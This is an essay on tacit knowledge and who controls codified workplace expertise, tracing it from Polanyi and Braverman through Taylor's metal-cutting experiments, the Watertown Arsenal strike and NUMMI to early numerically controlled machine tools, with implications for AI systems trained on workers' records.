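# Who controls the expertise that AI systems learn from workers

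## Tacit knowledge, codified knowledge and control over work

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Medical diagnosis depends on it. A student can memorize a textbook's list of symptoms for each disease, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. Doctors keep improving at diagnosis for years afterwards, and much of what they learn in that time could not have come from books.

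Most skilled work contains some tacit knowledge. Employers have long wanted it in a form that works without the person who has it, such as a table, a program or a set of rules. Turning know-how into such a form is called codification. Companies now also codify by training AI systems on recordings of people at work, the documents they write and the grades they give. Whoever writes the table or trains the model gains a say over the standard by which people judge the work, so codification is a matter of power as well as technique. Labor process theory, which studies how work is organized and who controls it, has treated it that way since Harry Braverman, an American metalworker turned publisher, revived the field in 1974.

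### What people know and cannot tell

"There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi wrote, and gave cycling as an example. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating a complicated pattern of muscular acts, but may have no idea what they are. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) while relying on the muscular acts (subsidiary awareness). A person cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a batter who looks at the bat loses track of the ball.

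Recognizing people works the same way. People can pick a friend out of a crowd, but any description they gave of the friend would fit millions of others. In Polanyi's day, the British police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics. Witnesses chose the closest matches for the eyes, lips and chin, but the resulting composite picture was still only one clue among others.

Polanyi accepted that a motion study can discover, at least in part, what the cyclist does, and that the findings may help in training. But the cyclist could ride before anyone made the study, so the knowledge existed without being put into words. He also considered motion studies "always incomplete", because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together. A teacher's instructions leave a similar gap, which the pupil closes by discovering something the teacher was unable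 to say. Polanyi thought modern industry still relied on such knowledge. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes a passage from Polanyi's 1958 book *Personal Knowledge* in which cloth and steel making still involve "unspecifiable know-how" that affects both the efficiency of the work and the quality of the product.

Polanyi's examples mix several reasons why people may not put what they know into words. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separated these reasons by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by living or working among the group's members.

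Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that the relational kind is tacit "for no deep reason". The knower may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. In the early 1970s Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and much of what they could learn only through contact with other builders turned out to be relational. A master baker is an example of someone with the collective kind. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how imperfect a loaf can be, because that depends on what the people who make and eat bread will accept.

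This division suggests what a record could capture. Collins holds that people can in principle make relational knowledge explicit by asking the right questions, and somatic knowledge explicit by studying the body scientifically. He holds that they cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". Collins wrote that before large language models. These train on so much of a society's writing that they reproduce much of its sense of what is acceptable, and his forecast now looks too cautious. But part of his point still holds, because a record of bakers' verdicts contains only those they have already given. If bakers and their customers change their minds, someone has to notice and update the record.

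The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to a newcomer. This matters for control because a worker may withhold know-how by keeping it out of the records from which an AI system could learn, and to an outsider this looks much like having a skill that nobody could explain.

### Four forms of codification

The oldest form of codified knowledge is the written rule. Anyone who can read a rule can dispute it or propose a change, but its usefulness depends on how well the reader can apply it. In another passage of *Personal Knowledge*, reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), Polanyi calls the rules of an art maxims that help people who already have some practical knowledge of it but "cannot replace this knowledge." For example, a recipe may tell the cook to knead the dough until it is smooth, but the cook still has to judge what counts as smooth.

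Recording a skilled worker's movements avoids the need to describe them in words. The worker performs the task, an instrument records the movements, and a machine repeats them. Engineers later did this with machinists and machine tools. The recording preserves the movements but not the reasons for them, so it doesn't indicate which movements should change if the next piece of metal is harder.

A rule base stores a specialist's reasons as if-then statements, which a programmer usually writes after interviewing the specialist. A program combines the statements to reach a conclusion, and people can trace that conclusion back to the statements that produced it and dispute any of them. But the rule base can hold only what the specialist is able and willing to say in the interview.

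A statistical model trained on examples needs no statement of the rule at all. The developer collects past cases, each of which pairs a situation *x* with what a skilled person decided, *y*. The model is a formula *f* containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters so as to make the total error over all the cases as small as possible:

L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)

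Here f(x₁) is the model's output for the first case and L measures how far that output lies from what the person decided.

A brewer may leave a batch to ferment longer when the cellar is cold and the yeast is old without ever noticing the habit, and so could not describe it to an interviewer. But if the brewery logs temperature, yeast age and fermentation time, a model trained on the log will link longer times to that combination, because the link reduces its error. Polanyi cites an experiment from around 1950 that shows the same gap between what people do and what they report. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. A record of their reactions would have been a better guide to what they had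 learned than an interview. The method works only if the data include the relevant cues or something that varies with them. If the brewer goes by smell and nothing in the log reflects it, the model can miss the skill entirely.

Japanese manufacturers already use both interviews and past decisions to capture workers' expertise. Mikamoto (2026), in *Real Subsumption and AI*, describes a system at Nichirei Foods, the country's largest frozen food company, that uses past production plans and decisions to work out how to place staff. Experts used to make those plans from experience. Kirin Brewery, where training a professional brewer takes a decade or more, interviewed skilled workers at each factory and built their know-how into a production planning system. Managers use this system together with past production records.

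The standard a trained model applies is hard to identify by inspecting the model. Usually no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "old yeast needs longer"; the rule, if there is one, is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes. People can test the model by changing one input and watching the output, but this tells them only about the cases they try. Training also counts departures from what people did as errors, so the model learns their bad habits along with their skill. If the brewers cut fermentation short every December because the sales office wanted stock, a model may reproduce that too, and nothing in it marks the practice as a commercial compromise rather than good brewing. The developer chose which workers' records to use and how to score mistakes, but a worker who sees only the model's recommendations cannot work out those choices from them.

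In *Vectors for Workers*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) places trained models in a longer history using what he calls the labor theory of automation, which holds that the way people divide up a job shapes the machine that later does it. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage wrote that the division of labor "suggests the contrivance of tools and machinery to execute its processes". His Difference Engine, a calculating machine, mechanized the method that the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had used to divide the hand calculation of logarithmic tables among many people. Pasquinelli sees machine learning as the same process on the scale of a whole society, with models that imitate "labour and collective behaviours at large". He also discusses Romano Alquati, who studied the Olivetti computer factory in the early 1960s and argued that its workers constantly produced information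 through the small decisions and measurements that gave the product its value.

This is a persuasive account of where a system like Nichirei's gets its content. It is less persuasive for systems that improve by trial and error against answers a computer can check, because those systems can find methods that no worker ever used. The origin of the know-how also does not settle who controls it afterwards, which is the question Braverman addressed.

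### Braverman's argument

An employer can calculate in advance what a ton of steel will contribute, but not how much work a hired worker will do. According to Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, the employer buys "the power to labor over an agreed period of time", and how much work gets done in that time depends on the workers' state of mind, their history, the equipment and the supervision. Early industrial employers tried to avoid this problem by paying for results. They sent materials out to households at piece rates, or paid skilled ironworkers by the ton and let them hire their own helpers. Employers who buy hours instead have to make sure that the hours turn into work. Braverman concludes that control over the work must therefore pass to the employer, since workers and owners want different things from the arrangement.

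To control work, managers need to know how it is done. A supervisor who does not know how long a cut in steel should take cannot tell a careful machinist from a slow one. Braverman finds three principles in scientific management, Frederick Taylor's system of studying work, determining the best method and having managers prescribe it. First, managers collect workers' know-how and reduce it to rules. Second, they move planning from the shop to an office, which Braverman calls the separation of conception from execution. Third, they use their monopoly on this knowledge to specify each task in advance, including the method and the time allowed.

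Braverman argues that planning work can be separated from carrying it out because a person can carry out somebody else's idea, whereas a spider cannot hand over the plan of its web to another spider. Following Babbage, he adds that the separation is profitable because an employer who splits a job into parts by difficulty can pay the skilled rate for only the difficult parts. The result is deskilling, meaning that the job now requires less skill. The current worker may keep the old skill for years, but the next may never acquire it. Meanwhile, the office builds what Braverman describes as a replica of production on paper, made before, during and after the physical work, and uses it to control that work.

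Braverman was extending Marx, who had distinguished two ways an employer can control work. In formal subsumption, the employer gives the orders but people work much as they did before. In real subsumption, the employer remakes the method itself, so that the workers' own knowledge no longer governs it. Mikamoto treats management as the means by which employers move from formal to real subsumption against workers' resistance, and argues that AI makes this intermediary unnecessary because it takes workers' know-how as data without meeting resistance. The Nichirei case fits that claim fairly well, since the system drew on past plans and decisions. Kirin's fits less easily, because the company had to interview its brewers, who could leave things out.

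### The critics

Andrew Friedman objected in 1977 that Braverman had confused "one particular strategy for exercising managerial authority" with managerial authority itself. Taylor's close direction was one strategy. Friedman called the other responsible autonomy, which tries to "harness the adaptability of labour power by giving workers leeway" (quoted in Qin and Cheon, *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, 2026). Responsible autonomy is the obvious choice where know-how is tacit, because an employer can't prescribe a method that nobody can specify. It also means that even after the employer has written down a standard, workers can keep some discretion, a recognized right to depart from the standard in a particular case. Mikamoto replies that such critics look at the outward signs of Taylorism, monitoring and supervision, and miss that Braverman was describing what any capitalist employer has to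 achieve. But if tight supervision and wide leeway are both forms of the same control, the theory no longer predicts which of them a given employer will use.

Richard Edwards divided control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and described three forms of it. In simple control, the owner or foreman supervises workers in person and uses threats and favoritism. Technical control is built into machinery and the flow of work, as on an assembly line. Bureaucratic control works through company rules, job classifications and career ladders, so that, in a line Qin and Cheon quote, "the firm's law" replaces the supervisor's command. These categories are useful for analyzing AI because one system can involve more than one of them. Software that suggests a worker's next step and scores the outcome is technical control over both direction and evaluation, while discipline may still come from a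 manager or a personnel policy.

In *Manufacturing Consent*, Michael Burawoy based his objection to Braverman on ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory that the sociologist Donald Roy had studied thirty years earlier. Burawoy asked why workers work as hard as they do, whereas industrial sociologists had long asked why they don't work harder. As Qin and Cheon summarize his answer, the operators played a game they called "making out", in which they tried to beat the piece-rate quota, partly for the bonus and partly for recognition and the satisfaction of playing. By playing, they consented to the arrangement that profited from them. Braverman's picture of workers robbed of their craft does not easily account for this consent. Burawoy's account suggests that some people will gladly hand over their know-how, for money or for the pleasure of being the example others must follow,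 but their willingness does not show that they will have any say in how the employer later uses it.

Paul Thompson argued that Braverman neglected workers' agency, including how their resistance changes technology, because he had deliberately left class struggle and consciousness out of his study. David Noble, a historian of automation, documented such resistance.

Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) reports that some critics also accused Braverman of "a wistful nostalgia for artisanal labor". Braverman, who had served a four-year apprenticeship as a coppersmith, anticipated this criticism. In his introduction he says that he was always a modernizer, that moving work from a basis in tradition to one in science is necessary, and that his nostalgia is for "an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would master the science as well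 as the craft. This is a good defense of his motives but a weaker defense of his standard of comparison, because almost any later job looks like a loss when measured against the work of an all-round craftsman.

Braverman acknowledged that industry creates new skills, although critics also complain that he overlooked them. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* quotes him as writing that capitalism destroys all-round skills and "brings into being skills and occupations that correspond to its needs", with technical knowledge going only to those who need it. He disputed the description of the workforce as increasingly skilled, as International Socialism's *Defending Marx and Braverman* notes. The distribution of skill may matter more here than the average. When a programmer codifies a machinist's work, the programmer's job gains skill and the machinist's may lose it, so the average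 could rise even as the people closest to the work become less able to judge it.

### Four questions for any case

Neither Braverman nor his critics can predict how control will be divided when workers' know-how is recorded. That depends on the arrangement, and four questions help show how arrangements differ.

An employer that holds the only copy of a record of its workers' expertise can train an AI system on it, sell it, or carry on without the people who made it. Workers who have a copy can at least show what they contributed.

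Someone with the authority to change a written work standard can simply rewrite it. If the standard is built into a trained model, changing it generally requires data, computing power and access to the model, which may belong to a supplier that neither the worker nor the employer controls.

Control over work depends partly on who may depart from the codified knowledge. Friedman argued that workers can keep discretion after their knowledge is codified, but a right to overrule the system gives them little control if every use of it counts against their score.

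Finally, control depends on who can still check the result without the system. If Polanyi is right that people learn this kind of judgment by practicing under someone who already has it, the ability to check will last only as long as somebody keeps doing the work. That ability is the starting point of what one can call oversight capacity, which is people's ability to notice that a system is wrong, show why, and get it changed. Somebody has to notice the error before access to the record, or authority over the standard, can help to correct it.

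## Taylor's metal-cutting experiments and the Watertown Arsenal strike

Braverman drew his three principles from the writings of Frederick Taylor, who learned the machinist's trade before he tried to take charge of it. Taylor came from a wealthy Philadelphia family, passed up university for an apprenticeship, and in 1878 started work in the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, attributes his rapid rise there to ability, hard work and close ties to the company's principal owners.

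As a manager, Taylor depended on knowledge he did not have. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he wrote that foremen and superintendents know that their own skill "falls far short of the combined knowledge and dexterity" of the people under them. The best managers of the time therefore offered good pay or promotion and left the method to the workers. Taylor's metal-cutting experiments were his most thorough attempt to end this dependence, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that he merely wrote down what workers already knew.

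### Two questions and twelve variables

A lathe turns a piece of metal against a cutting tool, which peels off a continuous shaving. The cutting speed is the number of feet of metal that pass the tool each minute, and the feed is how far the tool advances with each turn. A higher speed removes metal faster but wears out the tool sooner. Taylor wrote that every machinist therefore has to decide on every job how fast to run the machine and how coarse a feed to take.

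A third question had once been which tool to use. In *Shop Management*, his earlier account of his methods, Taylor complained that most shops left the shape of the cutting edge "to the fancy of each individual workman". They also kept different tool steels side by side, often with no way to tell them apart, although the best steel could cut at 60 feet per minute and ordinary carbon steel at only 12. Taylor settled the question by making a few tools standard for the whole shop.

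In 1880 Taylor got permission from Midvale's president, William Sellers, to study speeds and tool shapes by experiment. He expected to finish in six months, but the work continued, with interruptions, for about 26 years. His team used ten experimental machines, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips, and spent an estimated $150,000 to $200,000.

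They found twelve variables that affect the best cutting speed. Taylor gave figures for nine of them:

| Variable | Slower condition | Faster condition | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal being cut | Semi-hardened steel or chilled iron | Very soft, low-carbon steel | 1 to 100 |
| Tool steel and its heat treatment | Tempered carbon steel | Best high-speed steel | 1 to 7 |
| Shape of the cutting edge | Thread tool | Broad-nosed tool | 1 to 6 |
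| Thickness of the shaving | 3/16 inch | 1/64 inch | 1 to 3.5 |
| Cooling | Dry | Heavy stream of water | 1 to 1.41 |
| Depth of cut | 1/2 inch | 1/8 inch | 1 to 1.36 |
| Time between regrindings | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes | 1 to 1.20 |
| Vibration | Tool chattering | Tool running smoothly | 1 to 1.15 |
| Lip angle of the tool | 68 degrees | 61 degrees | 1 to 1.023 |

The other three were the diameter of the piece, the pressure of the shaving on the tool, and the power and available speeds of the machine.

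To measure the effect of one variable, the team had to hold the other eleven constant, which Taylor found far harder than the measurement itself. In the standard test, they ran a set of identical tools for 20 minutes each, each a little faster than the one before, until they found the speed that completely ruined a tool at the end of the 20 minutes. They then changed one variable, such as the thickness of the shaving, and repeated the test with a new set of tools. They plotted the resulting speeds and looked for a formula that fitted the curve.

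Taylor described this work in a 1906 paper to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In excerpts reprinted in *Machine Work Study* (2020), he says his team took about 14 years just to arrive at the 20-minute test. Shorter runs had given erratic results, and the team had lost six months judging tools by whether they became discolored. He reached the "rather humiliating conclusion" that people who started with what his team knew by 1906 could have done the 26 years of work in four or five.

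Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, admires the experiments but notes that Taylor did not explain how he fitted his curves or why he chose the forms of his equations. Statistical methods for experimental data did not yet exist, and Taylor's tables suggest that he relied heavily on judgment. So his formulas were less impersonal than they looked, although engineers could and did test them against new cuts.

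### Working the tool-life formula

The simplest of the three formulas that Taylor printed in 1911 links cutting speed to the life of the tool:

V = 90 / T^(1/8)

V is the cutting speed and T is how long the tool lasts before it needs regrinding. Taylor's book gives no units for the formula, but his experiments measured speed in feet per minute and tool life in minutes. *Machinery's Handbook 31st Edition*, a reference work for engineers, describes the general form of this equation as still the most commonly used relationship between speed and tool life. It defines the constant, here 90, as the speed at which a tool lasts one minute.

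In a passage of the 1906 paper reproduced in *Lesson 5 of Process Industrial Engineering ONLINE Course (Module)* (2020), Taylor reports that a tool reground every 20 minutes can run 1.207 times as fast as one reground every 90 minutes. This agrees with the exponent in the formula, since the eighth root of 90/20 is 1.207.

For a tool life of 20 minutes, the eighth root of 20 is about 1.454, and 90 divided by 1.454 is about 62 feet per minute. For 60 minutes, the eighth root is about 1.668 and the speed is about 54. Reducing the speed by only 13 percent therefore makes the tool last three times as long. Running just 10 percent too fast cuts the tool's life by more than half, because 1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.1.

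This helps explain why experience was an unreliable guide to the best speed. A machinist whose tool failed early could not easily tell whether the speed was slightly too high or the piece of steel was harder.

The formula does not determine how long a tool should last. In an hour of cutting at 62 feet per minute, three tools in succession cover about 3,710 feet of metal, while one tool running at 54 covers about 3,240. The faster schedule produces more only if each tool change costs the equivalent of less than about five minutes of machine time. Taylor included in that cost the time to swap the tools, the wages of the grinder and the smith, and the steel lost when the smith reshaped a tool. The "proper" speed therefore depended on the company's costs as well as the steel, and the office was much better placed than the machinist to know those costs.

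### From slide rule to instruction card

Taylor's other formulas were more complicated. A good mathematician would have needed two to six hours to find the right speed and feed for one job, often longer than the job itself took. Taylor offered leading mathematicians any reasonable fee for a faster method, and they told him that only trial and error could handle twelve variables. His own team kept trying for fifteen years. Around 1900, at the Bethlehem Steel Company, they produced a slide rule that gave the answer in less than half a minute.

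A slide rule has sliding scales marked off in logarithms, so that moving one scale along another multiplies or divides numbers. Taylor's formulas suited it because they consisted largely of powers. The tool-life formula, for example, becomes a simple subtraction:

log V = log 90 − (1/8) log T

The user of a slide rule lined up the known values, such as the depth of cut and the hardness of the metal, and read off the speed and feed. Bohn describes each slide rule as an analog computer that held approximations of a set of equations, sometimes for a single machine. Taylor wrote that any good mechanic could use one "whether he understands anything about mathematics or not". A mechanic who didn't understand the mathematics could see that a tool had failed sooner than predicted, but would have had trouble showing which part of the calculation was wrong.

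In principle, the slide rule could have made machinists more independent, since it let them answer both of Taylor's questions at the machine. Taylor reported that machinists used slide rules every day. But in the fully organized shop he described, a specialist in a planning department worked out the speed. Others in the department worked out the best hand movements and the time for each step, and the machinist received the results on an instruction card. Eight specialized foremen replaced the single foreman. A "speed boss" checked that the machine ran as instructed, and a "disciplinarian" dealt with anyone who got into trouble with the other foremen.

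Taylor reported that workers new to the system complained they were "not allowed to think or move" without interference. He answered that surgeons also train under close supervision with standard instruments, and that nobody considers them automatons. The comparison leaves out that a trained surgeon may depart from the standard method for a particular patient. A machinist under Taylor's system could not choose other tools or methods but could propose an improvement. If management's tests confirmed that the new method was markedly better, the whole shop would adopt it and the worker would receive a cash reward.

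The slide rules mattered to Taylor mainly because they supported this arrangement. In the 1906 paper he valued them above all his other improvements combined, explaining that they allowed managers "to fix a daily task with a definite time allowance" for each machinist.

### What machinists knew and what nobody knew

Taylor described his managers as "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" that workers had possessed and reducing it to rules and formulas. In his procedure for most trades, an investigator finds 10 or 15 especially skillful workers, preferably from different firms, and times each of their movements with a stopwatch. The investigator then discards the useless movements and combines the quickest of the rest into one series, which becomes the standard. Every movement in the standard came from one of these workers, though perhaps none of them had ever worked in exactly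 that way.

In metal cutting, by contrast, much of what Taylor's team found was new to machinists, and some of it contradicted what they believed. Shops had used a trickle of water on the tool, mainly to get a smoother finish. In 1883 the team found that a heavy stream aimed at the right spot raised cutting speed by 30 to 40 percent. Makers of self-hardening tool steel warned customers never to use water on it, but the team later found that water raised cutting speed by about 33 percent with that steel too.

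The most valuable discovery came from a failed demonstration. Taylor had gathered Bethlehem's foremen and superintendents to show that tools made from Midvale steel were the best, but they did worse than any others. As Bohn recounts, he first blamed the workers who had made them for overheating the steel. He and a colleague, Maunsel White, then tested tools heated to different temperatures. Heating the tools to around 1,700 degrees Fahrenheit damaged them, as everyone believed, but above 1,725 degrees they improved, and kept improving almost to the melting point. The smiths' rule against overheating had been sound for the temperatures they used, and they'd had no reason to ruin good steel by going higher. The experiments led to high-speed steel, which let machine shops cut metal several times as fast.

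Taylor concluded that the science of cutting metal was too intricate for any machinist to understand or apply without help. As evidence, he described a lathe operator who had made the same parts for ten or twelve years in a shop of about 300 people. After Taylor's team took over the machine, the same kinds of parts took between two-fifths and one-ninth of the time. The old method was therefore far from the best, but the operator was not necessarily to blame for the whole gap, because the team had changed the pulleys to run the lathe at a different speed and had reshaped and re-treated the tools. Taylor conceded that for a machinist such changes were often "entirely beyond his control, even if he knows what ought to be done".

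Some of what Taylor called workers' ignorance therefore came from their lack of authority and money. No machinist could have paid for a research program or cut up 800,000 pounds of the employer's metal for experiments. Taylor also argued that workers who did discover something would keep it secret to earn more than their colleagues. His own team also withheld know-how when doing so was profitable. According to Bohn, it kept its research secret for more than 20 years.

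Historians also distrust some of Taylor's stories. The best known is about "Schmidt", a laborer at Bethlehem whom Taylor describes as "mentally sluggish". Taylor says that after a raise from $1.15 to $1.85 a day, and by strictly obeying a supervisor, Schmidt loaded 47 tons of pig iron a day, while the rest of the gang averaged 12½. Nelson calls the story "largely apocryphal" and explains that Taylor came to rely on such anecdotes to reach audiences with little interest in technical detail. The cutting experiments rest on better evidence, since Taylor published their methods and engineers still use the tool-life equation. The Schmidt story deserves less weight, yet Taylor used it to support his general claim that the people best suited to a job cannot understand the science behind it.

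### The walkout at Watertown

Watertown Arsenal, near Boston, employed about 400 people, who mainly made gun carriages for coastal defense. General William Crozier, the officer responsible for army weapons production, admired Taylor's system and introduced it there. He did not expect a strike, because government employees had an eight-hour day, paid leave and other terms they would be afraid to lose. Westlander's *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* ("The first strike and its consequences", 2020) recounts what happened, drawing largely on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor.

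After two years of preparation, a time-study specialist named Dwight Merrick began timing jobs in the machine shop, where nobody protested. In August 1911 he moved to the foundry, where molders packed sand around a pattern to form a cavity and then poured molten metal into it. Merrick timed a molder named Hendry, who had twenty years' experience and objected that he couldn't do the job properly while someone stood over him with a stopwatch.

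Merrick set a target of one mold every 24 minutes, which would earn Hendry a bonus of a third of his daily pay. At 40 minutes he would earn only his ordinary wage. These figures fit a scheme that pays a worker for half the time saved. Finishing in 24 minutes instead of 40 saves 16, so the bonus is 8 minutes' pay, a third of the ordinary pay for 24 minutes. Hendry said that even 40 minutes was too short. A manager offered 50, the time Hendry had taken before Merrick arrived, but by then another molder had secretly timed the job at 44. A second experienced molder accused Merrick, who was not a molder himself, of making false claims and refused to be timed by him.

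Twenty-four molders wrote to the commanding officer that the stopwatch was "humiliating to us" and "un-American in principle", and asked him to stop its use at once. The next day the molder who had refused quarreled with Merrick and lost his job. The others walked out with him, without telling their union beforehand, and stayed out for just under a week.

The molders complained about being watched and about the standard itself. They objected to how management set the time for breaks, and said it did not allow for slowing down during dangerous steps. They also disliked having their work valued by its separate motions instead of by the day. A molder would know which steps were dangerous, but an observer who had never done the job might record the slower pace as wasted time.

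A few months earlier, Taylor had boasted in print that in thirty years there had not been "a single strike" among people working under his principles. Carl Barth, the associate who helped develop the slide rules, told him he could no longer say so. Taylor blamed the strike on inadequate preparation. His boast had always been weaker than it sounded because, as Westlander points out, he had consistently avoided companies with unionized workers.

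Boston newspapers covered the strike from its second day, and the molders' union took the matter to Congress. A special House committee held hearings from October 1911 to February 1912. The House published them in three volumes as *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*. The chairman, William B. Wilson, a former coal miner and union official, questioned Watertown's foremen about how well they understood the work they supervised, and their answers embarrassed them.

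When Taylor testified in January 1912, Wilson asked how workers could protect themselves against management. Taylor replied that they could refuse to work at the set pace, and that under his system the two sides were "the best of friends" anyway. He said management would investigate if a worker protested. When asked how he calculated the extra time for interruptions and delays, he answered only, "Through a very careful study." These allowances determined whether a molder could earn the bonus, and Taylor's answer included nothing a molder could check. Wilson also asked whether the desire for profit would lead employers to follow the golden rule voluntarily. "If they had any sense, they would," Taylor said. Copley prints this exchange at the front of his biography, *Frederick W. Taylor* (1923).

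The committee's conclusions, in Wilson's *Report* (1912), took up seven pages and proposed no legislation. In 1915 Congress began attaching conditions to military budgets that barred the use of the money for stopwatch studies of government workers or for bonuses based on them, and it kept such restrictions in force until 1949. The restrictions protected workers in government plants from the device they hated most, but they did not cover planning departments, slide rules or instruction cards, so managers could still decide how the work was done.

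### The Hoxie inquiry

Many private employers had adopted the stopwatch without the rest of Taylor's system. Nelson notes that machine-shop owners often brought in time study and incentive pay partly to draw workers away from the machinists' union. In 1915 the federal Commission on Industrial Relations had Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, investigate how scientific management worked in practice. Robert Valentine, a management expert, and John Frey, a union representative who edited the molders' union journal, assisted him.

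The investigators visited about 35 shops and found that practice varied widely and often fell short of Taylor's description. They also found that time study involved a good deal of judgment. The person with the stopwatch chose which workers to time, how many readings to take, and how much to add for fatigue and delay. Different choices produced different standards for the same job. This supported the molders' suspicion that management was presenting its own decisions as measurements.

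The unions' deeper complaint was about who held the knowledge of the craft. Hoxie's book on the inquiry, *Scientific Management and Labor*, reproduced an argument from the molders' journal that employers were gathering scattered craft knowledge, "concentrating it in the hands of the employer", and handing it back only as minute instructions. Fifth Estate's *Unionism and Taylorism* quotes Hoxie's phrase for what workers stood to lose, the "unique possession of craft knowledge and craft skill". While employers lacked that knowledge, skilled workers were hard to replace and could bargain for better terms.

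This argument holds even if Taylor was right that his science went beyond anything machinists knew. Whether the office had copied the machinists' knowledge or found something better, the employer no longer needed what they knew, so they lost bargaining power. Their bargaining power depended on whether they could get the new knowledge too. High-speed steel would have weakened their position much less if they had kept the slide rules and the right to choose their own speeds.

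Hoxie (1916) argued that unions and scientific management were incompatible in principle. Scientific management aims at constant change, while unions seek "fixity and uniformity". A union that has agreed on a rate for a job needs the job to stay the same, because management could otherwise cancel the gain by redefining the work.

### NUMMI and standards written by workers

Later manufacturers showed that line workers, not just a planning department, could study work systematically. Bohn describes how the Italian gunmaker Beretta adopted statistical process control in the 1950s, when it took a contract to make the American M1 rifle. Workers plotted measurements on charts that helped them tell a real fault from ordinary variation. They now investigated problems much as Taylor's specialists had, and they regained some discretion. The reject rate on the rifle-frame line fell from 15 to 3 percent.

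A car plant in Fremont, California, went further by having workers write the standard. General Motors had closed the plant in 1982 after years of poor quality, high absenteeism and bad labor relations. It reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, which ran it. NUMMI recognized the same union, the United Auto Workers, and hired most of its workers from the old plant. The management scholar Paul Adler studied the plant and published his best-known account, *Time-and-Motion Regained*, in 1993.

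Work at NUMMI was as standardized as anything Taylor had proposed. Each job took about a minute and followed a prescribed sequence of motions. Industrial engineers had set the standards at the old plant, but at NUMMI team members timed one another with stopwatches, picked out the best performance, and looked for ways to improve each part of it. They compared results with the team that did the same job on the other shift, then wrote the specification that both teams would follow. Anyone who found a better way could propose changing the specification.

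Within about two years NUMMI was more productive than any other General Motors plant, and absenteeism was far below its old level. Adler concluded that workers had hated having outsiders impose standards on them. Workers who wrote the standards themselves could use them to learn and to improve the work. This is strong evidence against the view that codification always takes control away from workers, and against Hoxie's conclusion that unions could not live with constant change. But the arrangement also depended on job security. The company had promised to avoid layoffs and kept that promise when sales fell in 1988, so workers could suggest a faster method without expecting a colleague to lose their job.

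The labor writers Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter had already attacked the system as "management by stress" in *Choosing Sides* (1988). They argued that it worked by removing all spare time and staff, so that any difficulty showed up at once and put pressure on whoever had fallen behind. When a team found a way to save several seconds, the plant could fill them with more work. Critics estimated that NUMMI workers were busy for about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with about 45 at the old plant. On this view, the teams had accepted the timing that the Watertown molders refused, and were doing it themselves.

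The critics were right about the limits of the workers' authority. Teams decided how to do each job, but managers set the line's speed and staffing. In 1993 California safety regulators cited NUMMI for neglecting ergonomics when it introduced a new model, and a later study by Adler and two colleagues traced how the rushed introduction had led to injuries. Still, unlike Taylor's machinists, NUMMI's workers knew how their standards had been set because they had taken the measurements themselves, so they could say which step was wrong and propose a replacement. They had no such say over the plant's future, and it closed in 2010 after General Motors withdrew and Toyota ended production.

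## Recorded machinists and programmed machine tools

The teams at NUMMI had to put a method into words before anyone else could follow it. In the 1940s, engineers had found a way to copy a method without describing it, by recording a machinist at work and having the machine repeat the movements. This technique, record-playback, soon lost out to numerical control, in which a programmer works out the movements from a drawing.

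In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) argues that numerical control won partly because it moved control of the work from machinists to managers. He has good evidence that many managers wanted this, but also that they often failed to get it because the new machines still needed skilled people beside them.

### Two ways to make a control tape

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape. Most of this work comes in small batches, so an automatic machine tool has to switch easily from one part to the next. Engineers planned to store the movements for each part on a tape, so that switching parts would only require changing the tape. Noble (1979) explains in *Social Choice in Machine Design* that the machine controls could be easily adapted from wartime equipment for aiming guns. Getting the right movements onto the tape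 was harder.

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. In their method, a machinist reads the drawing, sets up the machine and cuts the first part. Sensors turn the movement along each axis into an electrical signal, which a recorder stores on magnetic tape. During playback, the signals drive motors that repeat the movements on a new piece of metal. The system was accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

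Peaslee noted that the tape also captured adjustments the machinist made unconsciously, for instance to compensate for tool wear. But on playback the machine would repeat the correction at the same point, even with a new tool.

In numerical control, a programmer starts from the drawing and describes the part's shape mathematically. The programmer then works out a path for the center of the cutter, which has to stay one cutter radius away from the finished surface, and breaks the path into small moves. A tape carries these moves to the machine as coded numbers. If the cutter travels in straight lines between points, a curve needs many points. On a circle, the largest error is

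e = R(1 − cos(θ/2))

Here R is the radius of the circle that the cutter's center should follow, θ is the angle that each straight move covers, and e is how far the cutter strays from the circle. With a radius of 10 inches and an allowed error of a thousandth of an inch, each move can cover only about 1.6 degrees, so one circle takes more than 220 moves. Graduate students did the first programming of this kind by hand, and computers later did much of the calculation.

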